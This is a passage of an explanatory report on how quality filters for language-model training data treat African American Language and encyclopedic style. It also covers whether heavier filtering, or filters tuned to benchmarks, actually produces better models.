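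Three native speakers of African American Language checked a sample of texts from C4 that software had scored for the probability of being in the dialect. Even in the group where they confirmed the software's label most often, they found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of texts. They confirmed it less often when the probability was higher, and in just 23% of texts scored at 90% or more. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Even the texts with genuine features of the dialect were often poor examples of it. The annotators thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of those in the final version of C4, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

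Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters directly on web pages that the software had labeled as African American Language and an equal number labeled as White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave the African American Language pages lower average scores, which makes those filters more likely to remove them.

The main weakness of this test is how it chose pages. It used only pages that the software labeled with a probability of at least 80%, and in C4 the annotators had confirmed the dialect in less than a third of such texts. The African American Language pages were also shorter, averaging about 510 words against 785 for White Mainstream English. Lucy and colleagues had found that most filters give longer pages higher scores, so length could explain some of the gap. The test is good evidence that filters disfavor pages the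 software labels as African American Language, but weaker evidence that they disfavor the dialect itself.

Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as reference text, which is surprising because one might expect Wikipedia's narrow group of editors to produce the most biased filter. Topic may again be the explanation. In AboutMe, the classifier trained on Wikipedia favored pages about music, and many of the pages the dialect software picks out mention rappers or quote their lyrics.

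A second experiment used text with a clearer origin, namely hip hop lyrics, tweets and transcripts of conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets. Filters therefore don't treat all text in the dialect alike, and ordinary speech does comparatively well. But few such transcripts are available online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter.

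### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Different groups of people write about different things, which is a problem for all these comparisons. An experiment can avoid it by changing the style of a page while keeping its content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz had a language model reword 100,000 pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

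All three classifiers gave the reworded pages higher scores. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on its scale of 0 to 5, while the Nvidia classifiers' averages rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. FineWeb-Edu's scores also rose in each of the 26 subject areas that the researchers examined separately.

Rewording moved between 5% and a little over 7% of pages from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper's abstract gives about 7% and its main text 6%. FineWeb-Edu normally accepts only about 9% of FineWeb's text, so if the percentages for pages roughly hold for text, rewording everything would increase the amount it accepts by more than half.

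The rewriting may have changed more than style. A language model that turns a messy web page into an encyclopedia entry will probably also cut clutter, put the main point first and connect loose fragments. FineWeb-Edu's criteria reward coherence and clear writing, so some of these pages may have deserved their higher scores. The classifiers also read only 512 tokens at a time, and more of a tidier page's substance could fit within that limit. The researchers acknowledge that the process was noisy, so the rewording may also have introduced errors or new material.

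The experiment reworded the pages only in Wikipedia's style, so it shows that presentation affects the score but not that Wikipedia's conventions are the reason. Rewording the pages in another clear style, such as that of a good personal blog, would have helped to separate the effect of those conventions from that of clarity. If scores had risen just as much, the classifiers would be responding to clarity in general.

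The researchers also asked students to rate 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a Llama model similar to the one whose ratings were used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier. This suggests that the classifier may have learned to score pages too high from its training ratings. But the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap on ordinary pages could be much smaller.

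The experiment also has no information about who wrote the original pages. If the classifiers favor an encyclopedic style, people who learned to write that way at school or at work presumably benefit, but nobody has tested this by running FineWeb-Edu's classifier on data like AboutMe's.

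## Does filtering make better language models?

Developers filter training text because they expect it to produce a better model. Researchers test this by training copies of the same model on differently filtered text and comparing their benchmark results. Filtering usually helps in these experiments, but how much it helps depends on how strict the filter is, what the benchmarks test and how much computing power the developers have.

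### Too much filtering

In an early experiment of this kind, Leo Gao filtered Common Crawl with a classifier and keep rule much like GPT-3's (*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, 2021). Gao varied the strictness of the rule to make six datasets, discarding 41% of pages at the loosest setting and 93% at the strictest. Each dataset contained 40 gigabytes of text, so stricter settings required filtering more of Common Crawl. Gao then trained a separate model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) on each dataset.

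In Gao's experiment, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose as the filter tightened, then fell. On almost every task, a less heavily filtered dataset produced the best model, although some tasks were too noisy to show a trend. OpenAI's filter discarded about 98.7% of its data, more than any setting in the experiment. That doesn't prove that OpenAI filtered too much, because its classifier was also trained on Wikipedia and books, while Gao's was trained only on pages popular on Reddit.

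Gao's tentative explanation is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Random web pages with very low scores are usually spam or menus, so discarding them improves the text. Among the remaining pages, the score mostly reflects how closely a page resembles what Reddit users share, so a stricter filter throws out good writing of other kinds.

Gao trained two more classifiers to test this, one to spot text resembling books and the other to spot text resembling medical abstracts. Junk resembles neither, so a filter that tracked quality in general should have raised the share of both. Instead, the share of book-like text held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall earlier.

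### What a light filter gains and loses

Two years later, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to measure the effects of a dataset's age, sources and filtering. As far as they knew, it was the largest public study of its kind. Their quality filter was the classifier Google had used for PaLM and GLaM, with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as the reference corpus. They applied it to a version of C4 made without the "bad words" list.

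They tried four thresholds, along with an inverse filter that removed the highest-scoring pages instead of the lowest. Unlike Gao, they didn't replace the text they removed, so stricter filters left less to train on. The table shows how scores on sets of questions changed, in percent, compared with unfiltered C4. The average includes three kinds of question that the table leaves out.

| Text kept | Average | Wikipedia questions | Book questions | Biomedical questions | Academic questions |
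|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | +1.2 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 |
| 84% | +1.0 | −1.2 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 |
| 73% | +1.2 | −0.3 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| 46% | +0.7 | −1.2 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| 73% (inverse filter) | −3.1 | −5.0 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 |

The lightest filter worked best, but even the strictest, which kept less than half the text, beat no filter on average. The classifier's scores carry some useful information, since removing the lowest-scoring 27% of the text helped and removing the highest-scoring 27% hurt.

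A developer can't tell from a filter's scores which subjects a model will get better or worse at. Books score highly on this classifier and were part of its reference corpus, yet filtering at every threshold made the models worse at questions about books, and the inverse filter made them better. Biomedical and academic writing scores low, yet light filtering improved the models most on those subjects. Some of these numbers are probably noise, though, since the gain on academic questions fell from 6.4 to −0.3 between two neighboring thresholds.

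Quality filtering also made the models produce more toxic output, such as insults and profanity, as judged by an automatic rating tool. One possible reason is that books contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. But the inverse filter raised toxic output too, so the quality score can't be the whole explanation.

Removing the pages that the same tool rated most toxic instead reduced both toxic output and performance on ordinary questions, which fell by 2.7% on average when 61% of the text remained. Models trained on the filtered text were also worse at recognizing toxic language, which matters if a developer wants to use them for moderation. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the right filter depends on what the model is for.

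The study compared results by subject, period and toxicity, but not by dialect or region, so it can't show whether filtering made the models worse at understanding the people whose writing filtering removes. The models were also small even for 2023. GPT-3, released three years earlier, had 175 billion parameters.

### What a high score means

Developers often describe a classifier as a way to find more text like the reference corpus. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this isn't quite right. If a classifier has learned its task perfectly from equal numbers of reference texts and web pages, the score of a page *x* is

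*s*(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) / (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where *p*_ref is how likely such a page is in the reference corpus and *p*_web is how likely it is on the general web. The score depends only on the ratio between the two.

Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the reference corpus and 1% of the web, while another makes up 0.1% of the reference corpus and 0.01% of the web. The first kind is twenty times as common in the reference corpus as the second, but it scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.91. A page can therefore score lower just because many other people on the web write the same way.

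The researchers trained models of 350 million parameters on text selected with five different reference corpora. As they kept smaller fractions of the web, accuracy on a set of grade-school science questions generally rose. But with most of the corpora, the models eventually became worse at predicting the reference texts. In two cases, strict filtering left a model worse at this than one trained on the unfiltered pool.

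When one reference corpus was sorted by the classifier's scores, models trained on strictly filtered text got better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which most resembles ordinary web text. The classifier in effect filters its own reference corpus, and the text it scores highly happens to look more like benchmark questions.

Filtering can even make web text better training data than the text it is supposed to imitate. One experiment used the top 20% of web pages as a new, very large reference corpus. A model trained directly on this corpus answered 50.1% of the science questions correctly. Training a second classifier on the corpus and keeping the top 1% of its selections raised the result to 53.8%.

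The first version of the paper, from 2025, was titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*. The revision puts more weight on removing bad pages, which the researchers now see as the main value of quality filtering. This view seems to fit only part of their evidence. In the experiment with two classifiers, the better model used just 1% of the pages, and it's hard to believe that the other 99% were all noise.

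The researchers also tested whether the scores measure quality in a general sense. If so, training on better text should also help a model predict worse text. This mostly held when they made text worse by scrambling its words, but not for pages ranked by a classifier. They conclude that the scores come closer to measuring similarity in style or subject.

Training on high-scoring pages doesn't make up for leaving out low-scoring ones, so a filtered model will probably be worse at predicting the writing of people whose pages score low. This is an inference, because the study had no information about who wrote the pages.

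### When computing power is plentiful

Nait Saada and colleagues always had enough text left after filtering to train without repeating any. The largest developers may not. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens, but DCLM's filter leaves only 3.8 trillion.

One remedy is to train on the good pages several times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues) found that repeating heavily filtered text can work better than using loosely filtered text when computing power is limited. Another remedy is to filter less, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested not filtering at all.

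One study took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five different filters to it, ranging from a simple check for common English words to DCLM's full process. It then trained models of different sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as many times as was useful. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on the raw text than on most of the filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text when trained for long enough.

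DCLM's process left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, far too few for a large model, so the researchers used 100 million tokens for the filtered version. The raw text still produced the better model.

The models were judged mainly by how well they predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of text written by a language model. All three are fairly clean, so messy web pages evidently helped the models predict tidy prose. This makes the result more impressive, but it also means the main test provides little evidence of how well the models handle informal writing or dialects.

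When the researchers added web pages with the words in random order to the training data, small models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually improved. Shuffled pages still show which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris". The researchers think large models have enough capacity to learn from junk without it interfering with what else they learn, but expect false statements to do more damage. However, a small search of Common Crawl for exam topics found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it.

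To estimate what would happen with the whole archive, they repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using only the rule-based RefinedWeb filter. With a billion-parameter model, raw text gave better results after roughly one pass through the smallest sample and about ten passes through the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending this pattern to 240 trillion tokens, they calculated that raw Common Crawl would overtake the filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They reached similar figures whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the data.

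The figure is a huge extrapolation, because the largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the full pool. It also doesn't apply to DCLM's classifier, which might lose its advantage earlier or later than RefinedWeb's rules. The experiments covered only one standard type of model and no later stages of training, and they used text from before 2023, which contains much less AI-generated writing than the web does now. Nobody can check the figure directly yet, because it is about 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for the largest training runs so far. They cite a forecast of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, and they expect filtering to remain important as long as computing power is scarce.

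Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, also found that the best share of text to keep rose with compute, from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³. If their formula held, the share would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, far earlier than Mohri and colleagues predict. But their pool had already been cleaned once, and they warn that the formula may not hold at such extremes.

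If either projection is roughly right, the technical case for discarding unusual writing will weaken as computing power grows. Unfiltered Common Crawl would still lack the pages its crawler never collected.

### Choosing a filter by its test results

Most of these studies judge a filter by benchmark results, and developers often choose their filters the same way. Critics can object that this is circular. If a filter removes a kind of writing that no benchmark tests, the scores won't reflect the loss, and the developer will conclude that nothing valuable is missing.

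To compare reference texts for DCLM's quality filter, Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and averaged their results on 22 benchmarks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Their mix of instructions and Reddit explanations scored 41.0. A mix like GPT-3's scored 37.5, Wikipedia alone 35.7 and OpenWebText2 alone 34.7.

In another comparison, apparently with the same training settings, a model trained on data that hadn't been filtered by a classifier scored 38.3. On these benchmarks, then, filtering with reference texts like those Gururangan and colleagues criticized seems to have been slightly worse than using no classifier. But the difference from the GPT-3 mix is small, and the developers say they couldn't properly measure how much results vary between training runs.

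Sixteen AI researchers and graduate students judged 499 web pages as good or bad for training, with three judgments per page. The filter that best matched their judgments was a language model asked whether each page was suitable, but it produced a worse model than several simple classifiers that matched them less closely. Agreement with human ratings therefore didn't predict which filter would produce a better model. However, the models were again measured by benchmark results, and the instructions had encouraged the raters to look at the benchmark tasks first.

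Mizrahi and colleagues designed a filter explicitly to improve benchmark results, a goal left implicit in other filters. They took sample questions from ten popular benchmarks, measured which web pages most resembled them, and trained a classifier to find more such pages. Language models trained on the selected pages matched those trained with existing filters, including DCLM's, on the same benchmarks while using 35% to 55% of the computing power.

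On 39 other benchmarks, however, the resulting model fell to third place, averaging 44.2 against 46.3 for DCLM's filter. A model trained on pages chosen to resemble a single benchmark, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, did very well on that benchmark but scored 26% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing would score 25%. The researchers see this as an example of Goodhart's law, and argue that benchmarks implicitly guide progress as well as measure it.

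The ten popular benchmarks are mostly exam questions, trivia and short tests of common sense, almost entirely in standard English. Their scores would not necessarily fall if a developer removed nearly all of the little African American Language in a dataset. Li and colleagues list fairness and coverage of other languages among the areas where their benchmark needs to expand.

Developers have a good answer to part of this objection: filtering produces measurable gains, and many of them help anyone who asks a model a question, whatever dialect they speak. DCLM's model scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computing power to train. The gains also extend beyond the tests that guided the filter. When Mizrahi and colleagues targeted the 39 other benchmarks, their model still scored slightly higher on the ten popular ones than a model trained with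 DCLM's filter.

But the gains are uneven. In the same study's larger training runs, DCLM's filter raised MMLU scores to 63.1%, from 54.6% with data filtered by rules alone. Scores on everyday common sense barely changed, and scores on two sets of trivia questions fell slightly. A filter trained on clear explanations seems to help mostly with exams, which is a useful benefit but a narrower one than the word "quality" implies.

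Different datasets can produce similar benchmark results. The filter aimed at the 39 benchmarks and DCLM's filter produced models with nearly identical averages, yet the two filters agreed on only 32% of the pages in their top tenth. Developers may therefore have considerable freedom to choose whose writing to keep without giving up performance. These experiments didn't test that, because none selected pages according to who wrote them.
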